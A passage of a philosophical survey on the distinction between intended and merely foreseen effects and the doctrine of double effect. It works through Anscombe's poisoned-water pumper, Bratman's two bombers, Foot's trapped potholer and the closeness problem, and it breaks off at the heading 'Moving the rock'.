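
The worker's "I did not care about that" differs from "for no particular reason", which would accept the question "Why?", though the two may sound alike. The worker says that the poisoning came along with something else he was doing, which the man doodling on the napkin does not say about his doodles. If somebody secretly replaced the poisoned water with clean water, the worker would do the same work for the same pay, but the conspirator's plan would fail.

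Cavanaugh (2015), in *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe*, quotes a later passage of *Intention* in which Anscombe calls effects like this *voluntary* but not intentional. A person knows they will accompany his intentional action and could prevent them by giving up the action. Both the clicking and the worker's poisoning of the household are voluntary in this sense.

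Anscombe therefore disagrees with Duff and Bratman about the word "intentionally", which she ties more closely to the person's reasons. By her test, Barrett would not have killed the people near the prison intentionally even if he had been certain they would die, and the marathon runner does not wear down her heirloom shoes intentionally even if she notices what she is doing.

Anscombe says that even if the worker's answer is true, it does not clear him of murder. He knew that the water would kill people and he kept sending it to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, she thinks that choosing to kill an innocent person as a means is always murder, while doing something else that one knows will kill may or may not be murder, depending on the details. A doctor who gives a dying patient a painkiller, knowing that it may well kill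 him, has a good reason to accept that risk, whereas the worker only wants to earn his wages without trouble.

### When the excuse fails

We do not have to take the worker's word for everything. If he says that he was only doing his usual job, it must actually be his usual job, and he must not have gone out of his way to help the poisoner. If he called away someone who was about to notice something wrong with the water, he needs a believable reason. Several such incidents would make his story hard to accept.

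Other people can check only so much, though. One worker carries on because he does not care what happens to the household, and another because he is glad to help kill them. Anscombe imagines that they might behave in exactly the same way, and that each might only grunt when he hears about the poison, in which case only the worker himself can tell us what he meant by it.

Suppose the poisoner hires a man specially to pump the water, and the man knows it is poisoned. Even if he says that he intends only to earn the money, pumping poisoned water is his means of earning it. Anscombe therefore holds that he cannot deny intending to pump poisoned water, unless he is cheating the poisoner, for example by adding something he takes to be an antidote.

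It is less clear that the hired man intends the deaths. If he is paid as soon as the cistern is full, he loses nothing even if everyone in the house survives. In *Intention*, Anscombe says only that he intends to pump *poisoned* water, which already rules out the excuse that he meant simply to pump water. In 1982, she returned to the question of how closely an effect must be connected to a means to count as intended.

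### A little speech to yourself

Anscombe thinks that excuses like these seem too easy to people who imagine that an intention is a private act of the mind. If it were, a person could choose his intentions at will. The conspirator could pump the water while telling himself that he meant only to help good men into power and did not intend the poisoning. Anscombe finds this absurd, because the man is poisoning the household in order to bring down the government, whatever he tells himself.

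In *War and Murder* (1961), Anscombe blames this view of intention on what she calls Cartesian psychology, which she says has dominated philosophy and theology since the seventeenth century. Moralists who accepted both this psychology and the doctrine of double effect could make any action lawful by "directing" their intention away from the bad effect. In practice, she says, this meant "making a little speech to yourself" about what you meant to be doing.

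One of Anscombe's examples is a seventeenth-century doctrine that a servant may hold the ladder for his criminal master as long as he does so merely to avoid losing his job. The papacy condemned this doctrine. Anscombe does not say what the master is doing, so suppose that he is burgling a house. The servant holds the ladder and tells himself that he means only to keep his job.

But he keeps his job by helping his master up the ladder, and he would lose it if he let go and his master fell. Helping his master into the house is therefore his means of keeping his job, and he intends it, whatever he tells himself. He is more like the man the poisoner hired than the worker who was filling the cistern anyway.

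The servant may still not intend the theft. If his master climbs in and finds nothing worth stealing, the servant still keeps his job. A defender could therefore admit that the servant intends to help his master climb in but insist that the theft is only a side effect. This defense would not satisfy the doctrine of double effect, because helping a burglar into a house is arguably wrong in itself, and keeping one's job is hardly a grave enough reason for accepting the theft.

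Anscombe thought the same abuse continued in her own time. She describes a devout Catholic bomber who destroys a city and, by directing his intention, makes the deaths of the innocent "accidental". She also knew a boy whose schoolmaster had told him that the victims of the atomic bombs were in Hiroshima and Nagasaki only by accident. She replies that it is nonsense to pretend that you do not intend the means you take to your end. She kept the doctrine despite these abuses, and thought that moral thinking had been corrupted among Catholics by abusing it and among everyone else by denying it.

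### The prison and the child

Anscombe directs her complaint about people who deny the doctrine at Sidgwick. In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) separates his definition of intention from the moral claim he used it to defend. The claim is that a man is equally responsible for an effect he can foresee whether or not he intends it. She doubts that anyone would still defend the definition, but she thinks many people accept the moral claim, which does not need it.

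Anscombe concedes that this sounds "rather edifying", but argues that it has terrible results. Her example is a man responsible for supporting a child.

1. It would be bad for the man to stop supporting the child because he no longer wanted to. It would also be bad to stop in order to force somebody else to do something, even if that thing were admirable.
2. He then finds that he can stay out of prison only by doing something disgraceful. In prison, he would be unable to support the child.
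3. On Sidgwick's view, he is as responsible for the child's loss if he goes to prison as he would be if he stopped the money on purpose.
4. He must therefore weigh the badness of withdrawing support against the badness of the disgraceful act. The disgraceful act may well be less vicious than deliberately withdrawing support, so he will be inclined to do it.
5. Once he looks at the matter in this way, it is only reasonable for him to consider the consequences, and not how bad each action is in itself. If he reasonably expects no great harm, he can do something far more disgraceful than deliberately abandoning the child.
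6. If he turns out to be wrong about the harm, he can say that he did not foresee it and is not responsible for it.

Cavanaugh fills in the story with a journalist who pays for his granddaughter's schooling. A court orders him to name a confidential source or go to jail for contempt. Naming the source would be disgraceful, but perhaps not as bad as abandoning his granddaughter because he is tired of the bills. If he considers only the expected results, he may find perjury better still, because he can protect his source and keep paying the school fees, and the court will probably never find out.

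Anscombe herself holds that someone who acts badly is responsible for any harm that results and gets no credit for any good, while someone who acts well is not responsible for the harm. A man who goes to prison because it is the only decent thing to do is therefore not responsible for what the child loses.

Anscombe coined the word *consequentialism* for the kind of moral philosophy she thought Sidgwick's claim had made possible. She says every English academic moral philosopher after him accepted it. Her history is too simple, because Bentham had already played down the moral difference between results people aim at and results they only foresee.

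### Does equal responsibility leave only consequences?

Anscombe moves too quickly from weighing the two actions to weighing only their consequences. If the journalist accepts that he must answer for his granddaughter's loss just as fully whether or not he intends it, he has to give her loss its full weight, but he can still give weight to other things. He can think that perjury and betraying a source are bad in themselves, even if they harm nobody. The man in Anscombe's own argument begins by comparing how vicious the two actions are, and she does not explain why he has to stop.

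In a footnote, Anscombe discusses the "Oxford Objectivists", including W. D. Ross, who think that some kinds of act are bad in themselves. She says that their distinction between consequences and intrinsic values is unimportant, because they would let something like the national interest outweigh even the injustice of getting an innocent man condemned. This may be a good objection to Ross, but a philosopher who thinks that good results can sometimes outweigh an injustice does not think that only results matter.

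Sidgwick could also reply that Anscombe conflates responsibility with blame. In the sense Sidgwick needs, being responsible for an effect means having to answer for it. A man who goes to prison and a man who is tired of paying both owe the child an explanation of why the money has stopped. The prisoner can explain that he could have kept paying only by doing something disgraceful, while the other man can say only that he wanted to keep his money. They are equally responsible for the loss, but the second man has acted worse. The man facing prison therefore has no reason to treat his choice as though he were abandoning the child.

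This reply works less well for a man who stops the money to force someone else to do something admirable, because he can also offer a justification. Suppose he achieves as much good as the prisoner does, and the child loses the same amount in both cases. Sidgwick would have to look for another difference in motive or results, such as the child's discovery that the man had used her hardship to put pressure on someone. Anscombe thinks the man has acted badly because he chose the child's loss as his means, even if there is no other difference. The doctrine of double effect concerns this disagreement, and the prison argument does not settle it.

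The claim that a man can escape responsibility by miscalculating is also unfair to Sidgwick, who thought we hold people responsible for harms they could have foreseen with ordinary care. Anscombe herself states the thesis in terms of effects that a man *can* foresee. The journalist could not clear himself just by showing he had never thought about the effects of perjury. If he had thought about them carefully and made an honest mistake, he might have an excuse, but most people would probably say he should have one.

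Anscombe's rule is too lenient if we take it literally. Suppose the man goes to prison for an honourable reason, but does not bother to ask his sister to look after the child. He seems to have something to answer for. Anscombe could reply that failing to ask is a separate bad action. She also did not think a good action excused every side effect. Cavanaugh quotes a pamphlet she wrote as an undergraduate in 1939, in which she says we cannot excuse an action whose consequences involve a greater evil than the good of the action itself. Deng, in *Anscombe on Just War, Legitimate Killing and Double Effect*, reads the pamphlet and her later papers on war as one continuous position.

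### Absolute prohibitions

Anscombe has a better argument for the distinction in "War and Murder". She believed in *absolute prohibitions*, which forbid certain kinds of action whatever the consequences. Her examples include killing the innocent for any purpose, punishing one person for another's crime, and winning a man's trust in order to betray him to his enemies. She says these prohibitions are strict so that people won't be tempted by fear or hope of consequences.

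Suppose that an innocent person will die unless you do something wicked. Anscombe argues that if you are as answerable for the foreseen results of refusing as for what you do, you will be his murderer if you refuse. You then cannot avoid doing something forbidden, and can only try to choose the lesser evil. She thinks the doctrine of double effect solves this problem. You may refuse without being a murderer, because the death is neither your aim nor your means.

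Cavanaugh applies this to a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. As Cavanaugh reads her, Anscombe thinks Jim should refuse, and that by refusing he does not murder the nineteen people he could have saved.

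However, one could defend Jim's refusal without mentioning his intentions. If he refuses, Pedro shoots and Jim kills nobody. A strict rule against killing could therefore allow him to refuse if it applied only to what people do, not to what they fail to prevent.

Anscombe has a stronger case with deaths that people themselves cause. Cavanaugh quotes a 1982 lecture in which she observes that people will predictably die if we build roads or send ships to sea. If the prohibition on murder covered every death we foreseeably cause, we would have to stop doing these things. She concludes that it does not cover all the unintended deaths we cause, and calls this the "principle of side-effects". The principle does not specify when we may cause such a death, and she says many unintended deaths are still murder.

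The examples of roads and ships do not prove that the prohibition must depend on intention. An engineer who builds a road does not know who will die on it, and one could allow the road for that reason alone. Cavanaugh also discusses a submarine whose crew close the flood doors to save the ship, although the men in the flooded compartment will certainly drown. He suggests that these deaths are permissible partly because they are remote from the closing of the doors. It is hard to see how shutting a man in a flooding compartment is remote from his drowning. The distinction between means and side effects gives a simpler explanation, because the crew need to keep the water out and do not need anyone to drown.

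Even if absolute prohibitions need some such distinction, we may doubt that any prohibitions are absolute. In "Modern Moral Philosophy", Anscombe compares two kinds of injustice. Destroying someone's machine is normally unjust, but it may not be if blowing it up is the way to divert a flood, so expected consequences can help settle whether it is unjust. But she thinks no consequences could make it just for a court to punish a man for something he clearly did not do. Anyone who disputes this, she says, is only pretending not to know what "unjust" means.

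Anscombe refuses to argue with someone who thinks in advance that it is an open question whether to procure the execution of an innocent man, because "he shows a corrupt mind". She is kinder to a person who thinks so when he faces the choice, and calls him "a normally tempted human being". When she read the paper aloud, someone asked about a government that must execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen bomb war. She answered that it would be strange to have much hope of averting a war by obeying people who made such a threat. She also objected that the example allows only two courses of action, when the government might pretend to comply and arrange for the man to escape.

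This is sensible advice for a government, but the questioner could rule out that way of avoiding the choice and ask again. Anscombe admits that she cannot fully explain why a person should refuse to act unjustly regardless of the consequences. She says this would require an account of virtue and human flourishing that philosophers did not yet have. Someone who believes in divine law has a reason to obey the prohibition whatever happens, but someone without that belief may agree with her that executing the innocent man would be unjust and still wonder whether the government ought to do it.

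## The two bombers: Bratman's account of intentions as plans

Anscombe starts with what a person is doing and asks why, whereas Bratman thinks we should start with what people intend to do later. If a man is already pumping water, it sounds odd to say that he *intends* to pump it. We speak more naturally of intentions when someone has settled on a future action, such as running a marathon on Saturday.

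Bratman calls people "planning creatures". We don't have time to work everything out at the moment of acting, and we have to coordinate our own actions and fit them with what other people are doing. A woman who has decided to run on Saturday can turn down a late dinner on Friday and tell her brother where to meet her after the run, without reconsidering whether to go.

Bratman concludes that an intention is a distinct state of mind, which we cannot reduce to desires and beliefs. A man can rationally want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, even though he knows he cannot do both. But if he *intends* to do both, he has made a mistake, because he cannot carry out a plan that contains both. Bratman says that a rational person's intentions should normally be *strongly consistent*, meaning that she could carry them all out in a single plan if her beliefs were true.

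### Two pilots and a school

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) uses this account to compare two pilots. Both want to help win a war against a country called Enemy, and plan to weaken it by dropping bombs. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children and terrorising the population. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions plant. He knows that his bombs will also kill the children in a school next to the plant. He has worried about this a lot, but has concluded that losing the plant will hurt Enemy enough to outweigh their deaths. The two raids weaken Enemy equally.

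Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reprints the passage where Bratman says Terror Bomber intends to kill the children as a means to victory. Strategic Bomber seems to intend only to drop the bombs, destroy the plant and weaken Enemy, and the deaths are a side effect he expects. Bratman presents this as the commonsense view. He also says one can accept it without giving the difference between the bombers much moral weight, and that he is mainly interested in the psychology.

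Di Nucci's *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* gives the historical background to the pilots by describing how British orders changed in 1940. In June, the orders required crews to identify and aim at particular targets and forbade indiscriminate bombing. By November, Bomber Command was telling crews to aim at the centre of a city, at the built-up areas rather than the dockyards or aircraft factories.

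The philosopher Jonathan Bennett had already compared two such raids in lectures in 1980, but he described the victims only as civilians, who might have been workers at the munitions factory. Philosophers disagree about whether such workers are legitimate targets, but Di Nucci points out that nobody in that debate thinks schoolchildren are legitimate targets. Bennett also objected that Terror Bomber needs the children only to *seem* dead, which raises the question of how close an effect must be to a means to count as intended.

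### What each pilot would do next

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) describes three roles of plans. A plan poses the problem of finding the means to carry it out, rules out some of the possible solutions, and guides what we do. On his account, intentions also play these roles, and the two bombers differ in all three.

If you intend to do something, you have to work out how to do it. The marathon runner intends to be at the track by nine, so she looks up the buses, but she doesn't look for ways to wear down her shoes. Terror Bomber has to find out when the school is full and which bombs will bring down its roof. Strategic Bomber has to find out similar things about the plant. If he hears that the school closes on Wednesdays, his plan still works, and he may decide to fly on a Wednesday.

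An intention also rules out plans that conflict with it. Suppose headquarters offers to drop leaflets the night before, telling everyone near the school to leave. Terror Bomber cannot accept the offer and keep his plan, because he believes the leaflets would empty the school. Strategic Bomber can accept it, as long as the warning does not help Enemy protect the plant.

Finally, an intention guides what a person does while carrying it out. Suppose each pilot is nearing his target when he sees teachers loading the children onto buses. Terror Bomber will speed up to arrive before they leave, or turn and follow the buses. Strategic Bomber will keep flying towards the plant. If he destroys the plant and the school is still standing, he will go home, probably relieved.

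Strategic Bomber does not necessarily intend everything he watches. Bratman notes that the marathon runner might check how worn her shoes are to estimate how far she has run, yet still not intend to wear them down. Similarly, Strategic Bomber might watch the school throughout his approach because its tower helps him find the plant.

Bratman's account also helps with Anscombe's two workers, who pump poisoned water in the same way although one is indifferent to the deaths and the other is glad to help cause them. If the second man intends the deaths, the two have different dispositions, even if nothing happens to reveal the difference. If the household were about to move away that afternoon, the second man would try to stop them, while the indifferent man would keep pumping.

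### Choosing the whole package

There is a serious argument that Strategic Bomber intends the deaths after all. He considered a raid that would destroy the plant and kill the children, compared it with staying at home, and chose the raid. If he chose the whole package, it seems he must intend all of it, including the deaths.

Part of this argument goes back to Roderick Chisholm, whose archer intends the stag's death and the king's death together because he knows that one will bring the other. The philosopher Gilbert Harman made the problem one about decisions, by asking how a person's intentions relate to the conclusions of his practical reasoning. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, sets out the premises on which it depends. Applied to Strategic Bomber, the argument runs as follows:

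1. Strategic Bomber takes the children's deaths seriously into account when he decides to bomb the plant.
2. If a rational person takes an important side effect into account and goes ahead, he decides to bring about that side effect too.
3. A person intends to do whatever he decides to do.
4. So if Strategic Bomber is rational, he intends to kill the children.

Harman rejects step 2. He thinks a decision should be as simple as possible and should normally cover only an end and the means to it. Strategic Bomber can decide to bomb the plant and *merely* believe that the children will die. Harman argues that including the deaths in the decision would waste mental effort, because Strategic Bomber already keeps track of them in his beliefs.

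Rozeboom replies with the example of a father who cannot both go to a job interview and pick up his child from school. He decides to go to the interview. But he finds the choice so uncomfortable that he never decides to leave the child at school, and treats this as something he merely predicts. Rozeboom thinks that the father has not fully made up his mind, because he has not accepted what he must give up to go to the interview. If this is right, Strategic Bomber cannot settle whether to bomb the plant while treating the deaths as something he merely predicts.

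Bratman accepts step 2 and rejects step 3. He thinks we should choose between whole scenarios, including the side effects we have considered, and that this takes only "a certain clear-headedness and intellectual honesty". Otherwise we may fall into what he calls *Divide and Ignore*, in which a person notices each bad effect of an action and sets it aside without considering the effects together. Strategic Bomber would do this if he decided separately that the deaths of the children, the deaths of their teachers and the fire in the next street were each not enough reason to call off the raid, and never asked whether all of them together were.

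But on Bratman's view, a person can choose a scenario without intending every part of it. A choice ends deliberation, whereas an intention shapes what the person thinks and does afterwards. Strategic Bomber has chosen a course of events in which the children die, but he still has no reason to look for ways of killing them, refuse the leaflets or follow the buses.

Bratman appeals to a person's standing policies to explain how Strategic Bomber's decision can include the deaths while his intention does not. If Strategic Bomber has a policy against killing children, it would be hard for him to keep it while also making their deaths part of his plan. According to Rozeboom, Bratman thinks such a policy filters out the side effect, so that the person intends only the rest of the scenario.

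### What the reply costs

In *Contrastive Intentions*, Andrew Peet names more than a dozen philosophers who hold some version of the natural view that when you decide to do something, you thereby intend to do it. Bratman has to reject this view, so he needs another account of how decisions and intentions are connected. They can't be completely independent, because something would have gone wrong if Strategic Bomber decided to bomb the plant but formed no intention to bomb anything.

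Rozeboom thinks that Bratman does not supply this account. A person can avoid Divide and Ignore by *believing* that the whole scenario will happen, so the danger of ignoring part of it does not show that his decision must cover the whole scenario. Nothing Bratman has said even rules out that a rational person's decision and his intention might concern entirely different parts of it.

Rozeboom also objects that many people have no policy that would filter out the side effect. Suppose Strategic Bomber is callous, has no policy about children, and considers their deaths only because headquarters might complain. Nothing then seems to stop him from intending the entire package, although most of us would still say he was only trying to destroy the plant.

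Even if Strategic Bomber has a policy against killing children, Peet doubts that it gives him a reason to leave the killing out of his intentions. Someone with a policy of wearing a seat belt can make an exception in special circumstances and still keep the policy, so Strategic Bomber might treat the raid as an exception to his. And if he knowingly chooses to kill some children despite his policy, it isn't clear that leaving the killing out of his intentions avoids the inconsistency.

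These are good objections to the filter, but they are weaker against the claim that Strategic Bomber does not intend the deaths. The callous pilot would not follow the buses either. If intending the deaths means being disposed to plan for them and adjust to them, he doesn't intend them, whatever his policies are. Bratman could therefore drop the filter and rely on the three roles, but he would still have to explain why choosing a scenario normally leaves a person with an intention that covers only part of it. He could borrow Harman's idea that a narrower intention saves effort, but Rozeboom thinks it may take more, because a person who faces a whole scenario has to pick out the part to intend.

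Rozeboom's own explanation is that a person who is still deliberating already has a provisional intention towards each option. In one of his examples, a woman is considering whether to ask her supervisor for the Fourth of July off so that she can watch her son march in a parade. She notices that asking would also distract the supervisor from her colleagues' poor work, and she would be glad if it did. But she provisionally intends to ask *in order to see the parade*, if she decides to ask at all. Similarly, before Strategic Bomber decides, he intends to bomb the plant in order to weaken Enemy, if he decides to bomb it. Deciding fulfils the condition, and the deaths were never part of what he provisionally intended, although his decision includes accepting them.

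Peet would rather keep both premises of the package argument and change our idea of intention. In his adaptation of Anscombe's pump example, a billionaire pays Ben to fill a house with poisonous gas. After he starts pumping, Ben finds out that there is a family inside. He doesn't want to kill anyone, but he wants the money and carries on. Peet says that Ben intends to kill the family *rather than stop pumping*, but not *rather than let them live*, because he wouldn't try to stop them if they left the house. On this view, an intention relates a person to an action and an alternative, much as a preference does. We could say that Strategic Bomber intends to kill the children rather than leave the plant standing.

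Peet also argues that a side effect can pose a practical problem. Ben needs to find a way of going through with killing the family, perhaps by looking away or thinking about the money, even though he does not need to find a method of killing them. Strategic Bomber may have to steel himself in the same way before he releases his bombs.

This similarity to intending the deaths is real but limited. A surgeon who faints at the sight of blood also needs a way to get through an operation, but we wouldn't conclude that she intends the bleeding. Peet accepts that merely contrastive intentions do not rule out conflicting plans or guide conduct as ordinary intentions do. He says that readers who prefer to reserve "intention" for the ordinary kind can treat the contrastive kind as a different state of mind, and that little of substance depends on the choice. Someone who holds the strict view could do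 this and say that Strategic Bomber *accepts* the deaths. *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'* (2007) uses this term for a person's attitude to a side effect, and likewise traces the difference between accepting and intending to how people make decisions.

### Two video games

Di Nucci quotes the end of Bratman's passage about the pilots, where Bratman says he does not deny that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally. To say this, Bratman has to reject the Simple View, on which anyone who does something intentionally also intends to do it. His argument against the Simple View uses a case that does not involve side effects.

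A man playing a video game has to guide a missile into a target. This is difficult and he doubts he will succeed, but he is skilled and hits it. Bratman thinks the man hits the target intentionally, because he was trying to hit it and did so in the way he was trying to.

The man can use both hands equally well, so he starts playing two such games at once, one with each hand. He knows that the machines share a link that makes it impossible to hit both targets. If he is about to hit both at the same moment, the machines shut down. He will get a reward for hitting either target, and he thinks that trying for both gives him the best chance. He hits target 1. Bratman then argues:

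1. The man hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he intended to hit target 1.
3. He was trying just as hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and the same doubts, so if he intended to hit target 1, he intended to hit target 2 as well.
4. He knew that he could not hit both, so these two intentions would not have been strongly consistent, and he would have been irrational to have them.
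5. But he was not irrational, because trying for both targets was a sensible way to win the reward.
6. So he did not intend to hit target 1, and the Simple View is false.

A defender of the Simple View might say that the man intentionally hits *one of the two targets*, which he can consistently intend to do. Bratman agrees that this description fits some other cases. If you shoot at the only target in front of you, and cannot see whether it is labelled 1 or 2 on the back, you do not intentionally hit target 1 as such. But the man at the machines can see both targets, and he steers one missile by watching target 1 and the other by watching target 2, so it seems too weak to say only that he intentionally hits one of them.

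Another reply is that the man has a good practical reason to intend both hits, because this is how he can best win the reward. Bratman answers that the man only needs to *try* for each target. He can intend to try to hit target 1 and intend to try to hit target 2, and these intentions do not conflict. Hitting target 1 is then within what Bratman calls the *motivational potential* of the man's intention, meaning that he can hit it intentionally in the course of carrying out that intention, without intending to hit it.

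The man at the machines wants to hit target 1 and is trying to, whereas Strategic Bomber is not trying to kill anyone. So even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that people sometimes do things intentionally without intending to do them, not that they bring about foreseen side effects intentionally. Anscombe could accept the argument and still deny that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally.

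Bratman extends the idea to side effects, such as the wear on the runner's heirloom shoes, because people have to answer for them. He thinks responsibility should not influence what we say people *intend*, because we also use their intentions to explain and predict what they do. If we took Strategic Bomber's responsibility for the children's deaths to mean that he intended to kill them, we would wrongly expect him to follow the buses.

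### The pilots and the doctrine of double effect

Bratman left the moral question aside, but others have used his work to answer it. In *Intentions, Foreseen Consequences and the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Hills (2007) observes that many philosophers think the doctrine's most serious problem is the difficulty of telling intended results from foreseen ones. Some have rejected the doctrine for this reason, and some of its defenders have recast it in entirely different terms. Hills thinks neither response is necessary, because Bratman's conception of intention allows us to make the distinction.

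She holds that you intend what you chose your plan *in order to* bring about, either as an end or as a means. This suggests a short answer to the package argument. Strategic Bomber did not choose his plan in order to bring about the deaths, even though the plan he chose included them.

Di Nucci doubts that the example of the two pilots supports the doctrine. He reports that in earlier work he tested people's intuitions about the example and found no evidence that they see a moral difference between the two raids. He also argues that the example leaves out what each pilot believes would weaken Enemy.

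Di Nucci asks how the two pilots come to have different intentions if they want the same thing and both believe that killing the children would weaken Enemy and that destroying the plant would too. Bratman can answer that people often settle on one of two plans that attract them equally, which is one of his reasons for thinking intentions are more than desires and beliefs. But Di Nucci's main point is the moral one that Terror Bomber should not have set out to kill children if he thought attacking the plant would work just as well. Di Nucci appeals to the principle that if you can reach a legitimate goal either without killing anyone or by killing many children, you have a duty, other things being equal, not to choose the killing. He thinks this principle explains what is wrong with Terror Bomber's raid, so we do not need the doctrine of double effect.

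This principle does not fit the case as Di Nucci describes it. He supposes that neither pilot can destroy the munitions without killing the children, so attacking the plant does not avoid their deaths. He insists that killing children is still obviously worse than destroying munitions, and that Terror Bomber fails morally by settling on killing them. But if the same children die in either raid, the doctrine's defenders can reply that settling on their deaths is worse because Terror Bomber uses those deaths as his means.

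Suppose the pilots have different beliefs, and Strategic Bomber attacks the plant only because he thinks killing children would not weaken Enemy. Di Nucci points out that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school if he had shared Terror Bomber's belief. This could well lower our opinion of him, but it doesn't show that he intends to kill the children on this raid. Similarly, a man who would steal a bicycle if he knew it was unlocked does not intend to steal it while he believes it is chained up.

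## The man stuck in the cave: how close an effect must be to count as intended

In a *craniotomy*, as moral philosophers use the word, a surgeon crushes the skull of a child during labour. Surgeons once did this when the child's head was too large for the birth canal and they saw no other way to save the mother. According to Chyrowicz's *Niebezpieczne związki* ("Dangerous Connections", 2023), ultrasound and caesarean sections have practically eliminated the operation. Catholic moralists condemned it because they thought the surgeon directly intends the child's death. But they allowed a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, because they thought he only foresees the child's death.

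The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that the child's death in a craniotomy is not strictly a means to saving the mother. The surgeon only needs the head to be small enough to come out. If the child somehow survived with a crushed skull, the mother would be just as safe. Hart concluded that anyone who separates direct from oblique intention should treat this death too as an unwanted side effect.

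### "Only to blow him into small pieces"

Replying to Hart in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Philippa Foot (1967) admits that his reading is reasonable, given how people word the doctrine, but thinks it makes nonsense of the doctrine from the start. She tells a story that philosophers already knew. Some cave explorers let a fat man lead the way out, and he gets stuck in the mouth of the cave. Floodwater is rising behind him, and the others will drown unless they get past. They have a stick of dynamite. In one version, the man's head is inside the cave, so he will drown too if they do nothing. In the other, he will not drown, and rescuers will eventually free him.

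Suppose the potholers blow the man up and then say that they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot finds this ridiculous. She thinks people who accept the doctrine would be right to reject this defence, but would find it hard to say why. The potholers needed the exit cleared, and the man's death did not help to clear it.

Foot argues that the crushing of the child's skull and its death may be a single event, which the surgeon wants under one description but not under another. If so, she says, we cannot treat it as two events and claim that he aims at only one. This is a weak objection to Anscombe, whose view does not require two events. Her worker refills the cistern and poisons the household with the same arm movements, and she holds that only the refilling is intentional.

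Foot adds that even if the crushing and the death are two events, they are "much too close" for the doctrine to apply. She then asks, if anything very close to what we literally aim at counts as part of our aim, what the criterion of closeness is. Philosophers call the difficulty of answering this question the *closeness problem*.

### Civilians who only need to seem dead

Jonathan Bennett sharpened the problem with the case of a terror bomber who wants to frighten the enemy into surrendering. For this, the civilians only have to seem dead until the war ends. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, point out that his plan would work just as well if the victims miraculously came back to life afterwards. So the bomber can apparently say that he intends only to make people seem dead, and that he foresees their deaths with regret.

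If this excuse works, a man who poisons his uncle for the inheritance could also say that he needs only a death certificate. On the strict view, hardly anyone would intend to kill except people who want a death for its own sake, and the doctrine of double effect would forbid very little. The broad view avoids this, but it also implies that Bratman's Strategic Bomber intends to kill the children near the munitions plant.

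Bennett's bomber is less far-fetched than he sounds. Chyrowicz cites a 1941 order to British aircrews, which Di Nucci had discussed. According to the order, the final aim of attacking a town was to weaken its people's morale, which required emptying the town and keeping the inhabitants in constant fear. The order doesn't mention killing anyone, although such raids were bound to kill a great many people.

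But FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, gives a fairly simple reply to the bomber. The bomber plans to make the civilians seem dead by killing them, so their deaths are an earlier means in the same chain, and he is wrong to call them a side effect. FitzPatrick compares him to someone who aims a shotgun at a fleeing mugger's back, fires, and says he only meant to stop the man and recover his wallet.

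Whether an action would have failed without some effect depends on the person's plan as well as his end. The marathon runner would be just as happy if her brother drove her to the track, but she still intends to catch the bus, because that is how she has decided to get there. The bomber might answer that he would have been delighted if his bombs had only knocked people out, but this bomber's plan depends on lethal bombs, so if the ground crew loaded flares by mistake, he would have to send them back.

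The same reply does not work in the cave case, because the potholers do not blow the man up *by* killing him. Bratman's three tests do not show that they intend his death either. As Chyrowicz reports, critics of Bratman point out that the potholers choose a charge to clear the exit, would gladly use another exit if they found one, and would call for help if the man survived.

FitzPatrick also sees that the bomber can fall back on the potholers' position. The bomber can say that his means is only to hit people hard enough to leave them looking dead, and that neither their deaths nor any harm to them as such is part of his plan. FitzPatrick thinks this is sophistry but admits that it is harder to expose.

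### Measures of closeness that fail

One possible test of whether an effect is too close to a means to be unintended is whether the means makes the effect inevitable. By this test, Strategic Bomber would intend the children's deaths if he were certain that destroying the plant would kill them.

A stricter test would count a harm as intended only if the means *logically entail* it. The surgeon would then not intend the child's death, because it is logically possible for a child to survive with a crushed skull. Bennett rejected both tests, and FitzPatrick agrees with him.

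Anscombe's view that one act can have many descriptions is also not enough to show that the surgeon who intends to crush the child's skull must intend to kill the child. Crushing the skull and killing the child are the same act, but so are Strategic Bomber's destroying the plant and his killing the children. If being the same act were enough, both bombers would intend to kill.

### Accepting the death

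Some philosophers agree with Hart about the craniotomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Boyle pointed out that the child's death looks as much like a regretted side effect here as in the cancer operation. Boyle later defended this position with John Finnis and the theologian Germain Grisez in "Direct and Indirect" (2001). On their account, the surgeon's proposal is to change the dimensions of the child's head so that it can leave the mother's body. He *accepts* the child's death as a result, but it is not part of the proposal.

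By the same reasoning, the potholers propose to clear the exit by breaking up the man's body, and accept that he will die. It is harder for the bomber to claim that he only accepts the deaths he causes, because if he makes people look dead by killing them, then killing them is part of his proposal.

It does not follow that the potholers may light the fuse. They still need a good enough reason for accepting the man's death, and they have to treat him fairly. If his head is inside the cave, he will drown anyway, and the explosion shortens his life by perhaps an hour. If his head is outside, they save themselves but kill someone who was safe. Foot's potholers seem ridiculous partly because they talk as though their remark about small pieces settled whether they may light the fuse, and one can accept this account of their intentions without agreeing that it does.

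In *Plans and their Accomplishment*, Pruss (2006) describes a case that is harder to accept. An eccentric magnate who always tells the truth promises that if you follow his instructions exactly, he will give billions to famine relief, which will save a million lives. You must buy a gun, sneak into his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see. The first one you see is the zookeeper, and you shoot him. At your trial, you say you intended to kill a mammal and not a human being.

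It made no difference to your plan that the zookeeper was human, and you can weigh a million lives against his. So if you intend only what your plan requires, your statement appears to be true. If instead you intended to kill *him*, the person standing in front of you, however you described him to yourself, then your intentions would include more than the descriptions that explain what you did, and the surgeon could no longer rely on the difference between "reshaping the head" and "killing the child".

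### Moving the rock

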